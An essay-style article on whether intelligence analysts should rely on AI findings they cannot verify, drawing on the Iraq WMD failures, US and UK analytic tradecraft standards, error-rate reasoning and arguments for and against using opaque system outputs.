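# The verification dilemma in intelligence: using AI findings that analysts cannot check, or doing without them

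## Intelligence analysis and the systems that find patterns in its data

Intelligence analysts draw conclusions from collected information about foreign governments, armed groups and other threats so that officials can decide how to respond. The information is usually incomplete, and its subjects often try to falsify it. Agencies have used computers for this work for more than sixty years. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to search more material than their staff could read, but analysts cannot always confirm the systems' findings. The verification dilemma is the choice between using a finding that analysts cannot confirm and doing without it.

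### From collection to decision

In the United States, separate agencies collect most of the intelligence. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human sources, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other signals, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies imagery. Their material goes to all-source analysts, who combine every kind of intelligence into one assessment. The assessment may appear as a short article in the President's Daily Brief or as a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative written judgement the US agencies produce together. The agencies inform decisions but do not recommend policy, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, the US intelligence community's public account of its rules.

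Intelligence assessments are uncertain whether or not a machine has contributed to them. The office of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for the government's analysts. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says the basic reason is that information tends to be incomplete, conflicting or unreliable, and that analysts can reduce the resulting doubt but never remove it. Some of the uncertainty comes from the questions themselves. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. Where an enemy will attack is a puzzle, since sightings of tanks and intercepted radio traffic may settle it. What a country's foreign policy will be in ten years is a mystery, since no document holds the answer and analysts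 can only predict it.

### Iraq and the analytic standards

US analysts first underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and then overestimated them. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that its nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had believed. To avoid repeating the mistake, they assumed for the next decade that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 accordingly reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had mobile factories for biological agents and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no revived nuclear programme, no mobile factories and no substantial chemical stockpile.

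The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, published in 2005 by the presidential panel that investigated the error, traces one piece of bad information from collector to decision-maker. Nearly everything the agencies knew about the mobile factories came from a single human source, codenamed Curveball, who had invented it. Defense Department collectors failed to vet him, and CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they fit what the analysts already believed. Serious doubts about him surfaced before the war, but intelligence leaders did not pass them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to strip weak material from his speech to the United Nations.

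The nuclear judgement went wrong in a different way. Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies concluded they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story, so they counted even evidence against their theory as support for it.

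The WMD Commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq. According to its *Overview of the Report*, an estimate that rested openly on Iraq's past behaviour would still have been wrong, but far more defensible. The commission's more serious criticism was that the writers of the actual estimate had used nearly worthless secret reporting to make their assumptions look well supported, and had not told readers how weak that reporting was.

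Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 about halfway through the commission's inquiry, with both Iraq and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind. The Act created a Director of National Intelligence and required the director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the objectivity and tradecraft, or working methods, of finished intelligence. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the US standards through this Act to the faulty 2002 estimate. ODNI first issued the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

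The text that ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) put in place, since amended, has five standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources, and it must follow nine tradecraft standards. Under those nine, analysts should:

1. describe how good and how credible their sources, data and methods are;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgements;
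3. keep the underlying information apart from their own assumptions and judgements;
4. assess plausible alternative explanations;
5. address what matters to the reader, including the implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain whether a judgement has changed since earlier reports, and why;
8. make the most accurate judgements they can;
9. use visual material where it helps.

The second and third of these address almost exactly the faults in the Iraq estimate. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst must state the assumption and explain what would happen to the judgement if it were false. The analyst must also distinguish likelihood, the chance that something is so or will happen, from confidence, which is how sound the basis for that judgement is. An analyst might put an event at 70 per cent on excellent evidence or on almost none, and a reader needs to know which.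 The directive therefore forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence.

Britain draws the same distinction. Its analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low, and both countries tie words for likelihood to ranges of probability:

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
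| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

Under the UK equivalent of the directive, the Common Analytical Standards from PHIA (2025), assessments should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. Most of this overlaps with the US list, but the "auditable" standard goes somewhat further. Analysts must keep a fully referenced version of each product, with notes giving the main evidence for each judgement and any contrary evidence that affects it, and they should record the methods they used.

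Neither set of standards has a rule specifically for AI, and McMahon points out that the US directive does not explicitly address technology's role in analysis. But the directive's first tradecraft standard covers methods as well as sources, so an analyst who relies on a machine has to be able to describe how good the machine's method is, which is harder with some machines than with others.

### Four kinds of system

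The idea of having machines read for analysts dates back to at least 1960, when Becker's article *The Computer*, in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, described NSA experiments in which a machine compared incoming reports with an analyst's list of words and flagged the matches. Becker thought that machine correlations might one day suggest new hypotheses. Malphurs (2026) reassessed the article for the same journal in *We Have Been Here Before* and judged that Becker's questions about training, workflow and supervision still apply, although the systems now do work that Becker could foresee only in outline.

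Becker's matching program looked for words that a person had chosen in advance, so anyone could see why it had picked out a report. It is often much harder to see why the systems described below produce their results. A finding is anything these systems present to an analyst, whether a match, a pattern, an anomaly or a conclusion.

**A classifier** sorts items into categories. Its makers start with examples that people have labelled, such as thousands of satellite images marked "launcher" or "no launcher". During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. Given a new image, the classifier produces a score for each category and flags the image if the "launcher" score passes a threshold its operators set. The analyst receives a label, usually with the score. Classifiers can fail on material unlike their training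 examples. In GovCIO's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, an NSA researcher gives the example of face recognition trained only on people with certain features, which behaves unpredictably on other faces.

**An anomaly detector** needs few or no labeled examples. It uses a long record of ordinary activity, such as ships' tracks or computer network traffic, to build a statistical description of what is normal. It then ranks new events by how far they depart from that description. The ranking measures only how unusual an event is, so a freighter that stops in open water at night gets the same score whether it is transferring weapons or repairing an engine. Someone still has to work out which.

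**Link and cluster analysis** looks for connections in large numbers of records that tie people to telephones, bank accounts, addresses and vehicles. A program first decides which records refer to the same person, then builds a network from them. It searches the network for short paths between people, shared contacts, or clusters whose members have more ties to one another than to outsiders. It may place two men who have never spoken in the same group because their telephones call the same few numbers. If the program merged the records of two people with similar names in the first step, every connection it draws through them is suspect.

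A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can search a file store, open documents, and choose its next search based on what it has just read. An analyst can give it a question and ten thousand reports and get back a summary or a reasoned conclusion in ordinary prose.

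Prose can easily blur fact and interpretation. McMahon imagines a surveillance report on an espionage suspect who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A model might summarise this as "drove evasively". That may well be right, but it is a judgement, and the third tradecraft standard requires the analyst to separate it from what the surveillance team saw. Malphurs, who drafted his article with a leading model's help, found the model "more comfortable sounding authoritative than admitting uncertainty". His evidence is one officer's work on one essay, but the standards exist to restrain the habit he describes.

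Agencies can also chain these systems. For example, a classifier picks out vehicles, link analysis connects them to owners, and an agent writes up the result. An error by the classifier can then reach the analyst as part of a fluent paragraph.

### Counting a system's errors

Two measures, the hit rate and the false alarm rate, describe how well a system separates real cases from harmless ones. Suppose that 1,000 fishing boats leave a stretch of coast in a month, and a classifier examines their tracks for signs of arms smuggling. It flags 65 of them. The coastguard then boards and searches all 1,000, with these results:

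| | Carrying arms | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The search supplies the ground truth, the correct answer used to score a finding. The base rate is the share of the population that the system is meant to find, here 20 of 1,000 boats, or 2 per cent. The hit rate is the share of these real cases that the system flags, 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5 per cent.

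The base rate depends only on the boats, so improving the classifier won't change it. The other two rates depend on the classifier and its threshold. If the operators lower the threshold, the classifier might catch 18 of the 20 smugglers, but it might also flag 98 harmless boats instead of 49. Adjusting the threshold this way reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, without making the system any better at telling smugglers from fishermen.

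All of these figures depend on the coastguard having searched every boat. In ordinary use nobody does, so the analyst gets a list of 65 boats without knowing which are the 16. For a mystery in Dstl's sense, such as a government's intentions years from now, the ground truth may not yet exist.

### The volume of data, and the dilemma

Agencies turn to these systems mainly because they have too much to read. Dstl says that getting through everything available would take millions of analysts. That number is more a figure of speech than a measurement, but the British government's whole intelligence analysis profession has only a little over 1,700 members, by the Joint Intelligence Organisation's count. In September 2026 David Imbordino, head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that "Volume has always been a problem". He wants AI to sort through much more of what the agency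 takes in and expects it to speed up evaluations that now take days or weeks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

The CIA is moving in the same direction. In a speech covered by Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), deputy director Michael Ellis described more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and the agency's first AI-generated intelligence report. The planned "coworkers" will flag trends, help draft key judgements and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. In June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists, and that only people can decide which path to follow (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA, 2026). People also give final approval at the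 NSA, according to GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*, but they approve a system's compliance with laws and regulations, which does not guarantee that its findings are true.

Suppose a system working through millions of intercepted messages reports that two trading companies are fronts for one weapons-buying network. The analyst cannot establish whether this is true by examining the finding and its evidence, because the pattern runs through more messages than a team could read and nobody can follow the steps by which the system reached its finding. Under the analytic standards, analysts must describe how good a method is, which gives them a reason to leave the finding out. But they must also use all relevant information and not avoid a hard judgement for fear of being wrong. If the agency acts on the finding, it may repeat the mistake of 2002 by treating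 something false as known, but setting the finding aside may repeat the mistake of 1990 by missing something real.

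## What it means that a finding cannot be checked

Checking a finding means establishing whether it is true by examining it and the evidence for it. The analyst with the two trading companies faced two obstacles, because the pattern ran through too many messages and nobody could follow the system's steps. Other findings are hard to check for other reasons, and a remedy for one obstacle may do nothing for another. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the problem, also recommends fitting the policy to the source of the difficulty.

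### Five obstacles and what would remove them

| Obstacle | More staff | Better tools | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much data | Yes, if the work splits into separate pieces | Often | No |
| Opacity | No | In part | No |
| No ground truth | Only if the answer already exists | Only if the answer already exists | Usually, for a forecast |
| No access to the sources or the model | No | No | Only if the owner relents |
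| No time | Yes, if the work splits | Yes | Yes, but the deadline rules it out |

People can check AI work on a large volume of data only if enough of them can share the task. The Straits Times' *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes a project that uses AI to transcribe 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts, more than any person could process. But a reader of Hebrew can compare any one page with its photograph, and at ten minutes a page, 1,000 readers would finish in about a working year. A search for unusual pairs of callers among 50 million telephone subscribers, however, covers about 1.25 quadrillion possible pairs. At one pair a second, Britain's 1,700 or so intelligence analysts would need more than 23,000 years of nonstop work to check them all, so only another program could repeat the search.

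A system is opaque when a person cannot follow its steps from data to finding. It can be opaque even when nothing about it is secret. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students routinely write the procedure that trains a neural network, but nobody can survey everything that governs the trained network's behaviour. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how the network learns. Better tools help only in part. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld (2018) writes that developers can build a model simple enough to follow, which may perform worse, or attach a simpler explanation to a complex model, though the explanation then differs from what the model actually does.

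Ground truth may be missing because nobody has collected it. For example, more boarding crews could find out whether the fishing boats had arms in their holds. It may also be missing because it does not exist yet, as with who will govern a country next year.

Some findings cannot be checked because the reader is not permitted to see the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. An analyst is in the same position as the assessment's readers when an allied service shares a conclusion without its source, or when a contractor will not let the agency examine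 its model. Even access might not be enough, since METR saw the evidence and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### Are colleagues and instruments opaque too?

The best-known definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time, so a program may be opaque to an analyst and clear to the engineer who wrote it. Humphreys left "epistemically relevant" fairly open, since what counts depends on the process. *Grounds for trust* (2019) offers a more definite reading, in which the relevant elements are the steps of the argument that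 justifies the result.

One objection is that people have always relied on processes they could not inspect. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, notes that many processes in our own brains are inaccessible to us, although we can track their inputs and outputs. An analyst may recognise a voice on a recording without being able to say how, and scientists use instruments whose inner workings they could not describe. If agencies accept such analysts and instruments, it seems arbitrary to hold a neural network to a stricter standard.

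Humphreys replied to part of this by pointing out that when scientists divide a large project, the groups together can understand all of it, even though no single person does. In most simulations, the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. This answers the comparison with divided labour, and probably the one with most instruments, since engineers can usually trace a signal from one end to the other. It is a weaker reply to the comparison with an analyst who recognises a voice, because no group can trace that process either.

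With a human analyst, the agency can ask questions and draw on long experience of how people mishear recordings. AI systems also make mistakes that no human would, as Weld notes, so experience of human error is a poor guide to theirs. The objection still shows that opacity alone is no reason to reject a finding. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) observes that people can come to trust a method without understanding how it works, for example because it has a good record.

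Opacity also matters less when an analyst can check a result without knowing how the system produced it. Suppose an opaque classifier picks out a photograph and an analyst then looks at it. According to *Grounds for trust*, the photograph justifies the analyst's conclusion, and the classifier's steps are not part of the argument. Those steps matter when the classifier's output is the only support for the conclusion.

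### Checking, reproducing, corroborating, explaining and validating

Analysts can do four other things that resemble checking. To reproduce a finding is to reach it again from the same data, by hand or by another method. To corroborate it is to support it with evidence that does not depend on the system or data that produced it. To explain it is to show how the system got from the data to the finding. To validate the system is to measure how often it is right on cases whose answers are known. Each of the five can succeed where the others fail, as these invented cases show:

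- *Checking.* In one run out of fifty, an AI agent finds the key to an old cipher. The key turns a long letter into readable text, so it is right. Later runs do not find it again, no other document bears on the letter, nobody can trace how the agent got there, and nobody has scored it on other ciphers.
- *Reproducing.* Two opaque programs, neither ever scored, find the same ring of callers in the same telephone records. Both used a file that had merged two men with similar names, and nothing in the records gives the mistake away. The agency has no other evidence about the ring.
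- *Corroborating.* A new and opaque model reports, from intercepted messages, that a warehouse holds rockets. The agency then deletes the messages, as its retention rules require. A human source who knows nothing of the intercepts has seen rockets there.
- *Explaining.* A scoring rule gives a freighter five points for stopping at night and four for switching off its transponder, and the log records both. The log is all that survives. The ship's track is gone, its cargo is ashore, no witness has come forward, and nobody has tested whether the points predict smuggling.
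- *Validating.* A partner service measures its classifier's error rates on boats it has searched, then passes on a flag for one more boat without the track or the program. The receiving agency knows how often such flags are right. It cannot examine, rerun or explain this one, and has no other information about the boat.

### Hard to find and hard to check

A finding can be hard to reach but easy to check, or the reverse, so the difficulty of the search is a poor guide to whether an analyst can confirm the result.

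When a classifier outlines a missile launcher in a satellite photograph, an imagery analyst can easily check the finding, at least in part, by looking inside the outline. Weld reproduces a well-known example in which an imperceptible change to a picture of a panda made a classifier label it a gibbon. A person would still see a panda, so a glance would catch that kind of error. A glance would not always catch a good decoy, because the photograph shows the shape of a launcher and not whether it works. Looking at the launchers the classifier flagged also does not reveal the ones it missed.

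The key to a cipher can be much harder to find than to check. The Straits Times reported that in 2026 Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The letter had gone unsolved for more than 200 years before the model solved it in six hours. Church then spent some evenings going over the solution and asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. The message filled two dozen lines and gave the positions of French and allied troops. A wrong key applied to that much text would almost certainly produce nonsense, so a person who could not have found the key can still recognise that it works. If a message had only a few letters, several keys might produce sensible words, and the check would be much weaker.

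The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, is far too long for a person to check by reading. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who developed it with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. At ten seconds a line, a person reading eight hours a day would need more than sixteen years to finish it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

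The checker can do this because each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker itself might have a bug, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spate of bugs found in such checkers earlier in the year. Lean's users therefore run several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof have been proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

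People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. The proof is correct, but it still lacked a complete human explanation when Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) appeared a few days later.

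Suppose a program flags a suspicious calling pattern among those 50 million subscribers, in which six telephones call one another in a fixed order every Thursday and are then silent for a week. An analyst can confirm in minutes that the calls took place. The claim that the pattern is unusual depends on everyone else's calls, so only another program can reproduce it. The claim that the six owners are plotting something goes beyond the telephone records and needs corroboration from a search or an informant. An analyst who has confirmed the calls may feel that the finding is sound without having checked the claim of a plot, which is its most important part.

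A forecast of a coup poses a different problem because the coup has not happened yet. The analyst can examine the evidence for the forecast, such as reports of troop movements or a quarrel between generals, but may not learn whether it was right until too late to be useful. The analyst may never learn, because a government that receives the warning might arrest the plotters, and then nobody knows whether the coup would have taken place. If the system put the chance at 30 per cent, neither a coup nor the absence of one would show that the estimate was wrong. Only a long series of forecasts can show whether events the system rates at 30 per cent happen about three times in ten.

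### Why intelligence patterns usually lack a checker

Some intelligence findings can be checked by a test close to Lean's checker. For example, an analyst can check a recovered password by trying it on the file. Most patterns have no comparable test, and the trading companies show why.

A proof checker needs an exact statement. "These two companies are fronts for one weapons-buying network" is not exact enough, because it doesn't specify how much shared ownership makes a network, or whether a company that sells mostly tractors counts as a front. Even in mathematics, the code given to the checker may omit the claim that matters. Xena counted about 38 papers whose code never stated the main theorem, out of some 290 that OpenAI had released with Lean code.

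Even with a better definition, the evidence would not prove the conclusion. The companies may share an address, an accountant and a shipping agent because they rent rooms in the same cheap office block. Every fact about them could be true and the conclusion still false, which cannot happen in a valid proof. The facts may also be wrong, since an adversary can plant messages. Weld similarly argues, about planning software, that a proof cannot be trusted if its premises may be incorrect.

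Analysts can partly check deciphered text by reading it, because a wrong decipherment rarely makes sense by accident. Link analysis, however, can produce a convincing network diagram from the records of people who have done nothing wrong, so a plausible diagram does not offer the same reassurance.

An agency can also infer less from AI's recent successes when it has no way to check a finding. Epoch AI, a research group, found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can test an answer and developers can use the result in training. Models have done less well at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR tests in which models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical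 arguments. A model's ability to prove a famous theorem is therefore weak evidence that it is right about two trading companies.

### What a citation lets an analyst check

Language models can attach a source to each sentence they write, which makes some checks quick. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 reports and writes a summary that cites twelve of them. An analyst can open all twelve in an hour or so and confirm that each contains the fact attributed to it. But the reports themselves may be wrong. A summary of Curveball's false stories about mobile weapons factories, for example, could have cited every one of them accurately.

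Claims that something is absent are harder to check. If the summary states that no report mentions a meeting between the minister and the general, there is no passage to cite, and the analyst would have to look through the other 9,988 reports. Reading 300 of them at random and finding no meeting would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent mention one. But 1 per cent is about 100 reports, and a single report of a meeting would make the statement false.

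A pattern across millions of records is hard to check for a different reason. If the agent cited every record, the analyst would have to read them all. It could cite a few examples instead, but these might all be genuine, as the Thursday calls were, without showing that the pattern is rare or that it means anything.

### The cost of redoing the work

When citations are not enough to check a finding, the analyst might try to reproduce it by hand. METR's measurements give a rough idea of how long that would take. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a set of hard tasks with checkable answers.

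Redoing one task of that length would take a person more than three working days. Redoing 65, one for each boat the classifier flagged in a month, would take 1,755 hours, or about a working year. Skipping the checks would be risky too, since the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. Kinniment and colleagues also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, a single finding could represent nearly seven weeks of human work by late 2027.

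These figures are rough for intelligence work because METR's tasks are largely software. The hours are also less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis under different assumptions and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27 hours anywhere between about 12 and 62. Even 12 hours is more than an analyst can spend on every finding from a system that produces dozens a day.

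A second AI system could redo the work much faster, but it would be reproducing the finding from the same data. If that data treated two men as one, the second system could make the same mistake.

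## The arguments for using such findings and for refusing them

Suppose the analyst has given up on checking the finding about the two trading companies and must now decide whether to include it in an assessment that is due. The US directive on analytic standards contains reasons for both choices, so citing it is not enough to settle the question.

### The argument for refusal

The case for leaving the finding out has two premises and a conclusion:

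1. An assessment must rest on sources and reasoning that the analyst can describe.
2. If analysts cannot check a finding, they cannot describe the sources and reasoning behind it.
3. Therefore, a finding that analysts cannot check may not support an assessment.

Someone can accept this conclusion and still believe that the two companies are fronts. The argument is about which claims an assessment may rely on, and even a true claim can be a poor basis for one if nobody can say where it came from.

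Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, gave a practical reason for insisting on sources that analysts can describe. She had once briefed President George W. Bush, and she could not imagine answering a president's "why" with "because the black box just told me so", according to Breaking Defense. She was talking about generative AI, and complained that users don't know what information it searches or what biases its programmers have. A president who hears that two companies are fronts may freeze their accounts or ask an ally to raid them. How far he should go depends on whether the claim rests on an intercepted order for missile parts or on a shared telephone number.

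Reasons also let colleagues find mistakes. When most US agencies decided that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, the sceptics could dispute the reasoning by pointing to rockets with the same dimensions, though they lost the argument. A colleague who doubts an opaque finding has much less reasoning to dispute.

In 2024 McMahon, a US government analyst, worked out what a generative AI tool would have to do for its users to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards. One of these requires analysts to keep information apart from assumptions and judgements. To meet it, McMahon demands replicability, meaning that the tool must cite its source documents so that an analyst can compare its claims with the originals and recreate its findings. The tool must also show which words it has copied. It must characterise facts only when the analyst asks it to, and explain its basis for doing so. Its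 assumptions must be consistent, and it must revise its conclusions when the evidence changes. In McMahon's example of the espionage suspect's erratic driving, if a later report revealed that somebody else was driving, the tool would have to change its findings about the suspect.

The other standard, on alternative explanations, requires the tool to offer plausible alternatives, state the assumptions behind them and explain why they are less persuasive than its main judgement.

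A summary of a dozen reports could pass this test. The finding about the trading companies would struggle:

| McMahon's condition | Summary citing twelve reports | Pattern across millions of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst can open the sources and recreate the finding | Yes, in an hour or so | No |
| Tool marks what it has copied | Easy to confirm | Possible only for sample messages |
| Facts stay apart from characterisations | Easy to confirm | Doubtful, since "front" is a characterisation |
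| Tool revises its findings when evidence changes | Analyst can add a report and see | Analyst can rerun the system and see |
| Tool explains why alternatives are weaker | Analyst can compare the explanation with the reports | Analyst can read the explanation but not test it |

McMahon concludes that analysts whose tool cannot meet the conditions are unlikely to meet the standards. He set the conditions without testing a tool. Some have become easier to meet since he wrote. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* notes that AI tools can now test alternative hypotheses at scale, which used to take analysts a great deal of time. But testing more hypotheses does not help a person recreate a pattern that runs through millions of messages.

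### What analysts must be able to describe

The argument for refusal applies only to findings that are opaque or that rest on more data than analysts can read. Analysts can describe the sources and reasoning behind other findings, even when they cannot check them. For example, they can explain the rule that scored the freighter for stopping at night, although nobody can find out whether the ship was smuggling. They can also explain a forecast that follows openly from reports of troop movements.

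Even there, much depends on what "describe" means. The directive asks analysts to describe the *quality and credibility* of their sources, data and methods, and they can sometimes do that for a method nobody can follow. For instance, the partner service that shares flags on boats knows how often its classifier was right about boats it had searched. If describing a method means stating its quality, analysts can describe some opaque findings. If it means retracing the method's steps, they cannot, but the directive does not require that. The argument needs a single meaning that makes both premises true, and neither of these does.

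Someone who favors refusing such findings could reply that the directive requires too little and that a president deserves reasons rather than a score. But human analysts often don't provide adequate reasons either. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the finished document usually leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. The reader can at least call the analyst and ask about them.

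Analysts could include the finding and label it unconfirmed, as they already do with doubtful human sources. The best reply is that the label may not work. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, that analysts may give them too much weight, and that convincing but wrong hypotheses can spread as analysts share their work. Including a doubtful finding would do little harm if readers discounted it by the right amount, but if they don't, a flat ban might produce better assessments than a rule that relies on their judgement. It would take experiments, not warnings, to establish that readers misjudge findings labelled this way.

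A complete ban would also be a bigger change than it sounds. Brown (2024) points out in *The Incalculable Element* that parts of the US intelligence community have worked on AI for decades, using early machine learning to mine the data from technical collection and to spot irregularities in overhead surveillance. McMahon adds that analysts may not know when an AI tool has shaped the results they are working from. His proposed rule covers analysts' judgements but not the bulk processing behind them. Anyone who wants to refuse all opaque findings has to explain what should happen to those that already reach analysts as ordinary reporting.

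### The argument for use

The case for putting the finding in has the same form:

1. An assessment must draw on all the relevant information available.
2. Machines find patterns in that information that people cannot find.
3. Therefore, an agency that refuses the machines' findings leaves available information out of its assessments.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) warns in its summary that choosing not to use AI risks breaching the British standard that intelligence assessments be comprehensive. One interviewee went further and said that being unable to use AI on growing volumes of data could end in "intelligence failure". Hughes, Carter and colleagues wrote the paper at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

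The body of the report states more cautiously that refusing the available tools breaches the standard *if* somebody can demonstrate that AI provides insights beyond what other methods could. This is hard to demonstrate for a system whose findings nobody can check. The agency would have to test the system on cases with known answers, or wait to see whether events confirm its findings. Until then, the agency does not know whether it has lost anything by refusing the findings. If a program that links trading companies is untested, it is too early to call its claims information.

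Treating a finding as "available information" raises a related problem. The intercepted messages are information, but the claim that two companies belong to one network is an inference from them, and the directive requires analysts to distinguish the two. An agency that rejects the inference does still have the messages, but analysts are unlikely to read them if the database is too large to search by hand, so the information is available only in a limited sense.

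Processing more data does not always widen coverage. Hughes and colleagues worry about a system that keeps searching the same kind of material and ignores everything else. A program tuned to known arms networks might process every message an agency collects and still miss smugglers who had started using a charity. They also advise against using a black-box model where an explainable method could fully answer the question, since the opacity then adds risk without any benefit. The argument for using AI findings is therefore strongest when the system has a demonstrated record and no more transparent method would be adequate.

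### Accepting risk and correcting mistakes

In a June 2026 speech that the CIA published, its director, John Ratcliffe, argued for moving quickly. He said that acquiring a new technology used to take the agency up to two years, with at least nine more months for a security assessment, by which time the technology was out of date. He proposed instead to take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, goes further in *AI+ Intelligence*, claiming that the operational risk of not using AI outweighs the security risk of using it.

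Both are right that doing without a technology has disadvantages. But Ratcliffe was defending the adoption of technology in general, and a tool's security risk differs from the risk that its findings are false. An agency could buy the program quickly, secure it well and still be wrong about the trading companies.

Correcting course also requires learning about mistakes. One of Ratcliffe's examples was the technology-enabled search that found a crewman whose F-15E had gone down during operations against Iran. Rescuers in such a search learn that a location is wrong when they go there and find nobody. Freezing two companies' accounts provides very little feedback. Both companies will probably close, whether they were buying weapons or selling tractors, and the agency may count their closure as a success. It could therefore continue such an experiment for years without correcting any mistakes.

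### The argument from delegation

People in government don't check most of the intelligence they receive. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making to others. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so case officers recruit someone who can. Agencies photograph an enemy's missiles from space because a military planner cannot go and look at them.

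This description suggests a further argument for using findings that analysts cannot check:

1. Decision-makers reasonably rely on intelligence that they cannot check themselves.
2. An analyst who relies on a machine's finding is in the same position as a decision-maker who relies on an analyst.
3. Therefore, analysts may reasonably rely on findings that they cannot check.

People fighting wars depend on analytic models at every level, whether they know it or not (NDU Press, 2026). But the argument needs this reliance to be reasonable as well as common, and people can unknowingly depend on something they shouldn't.

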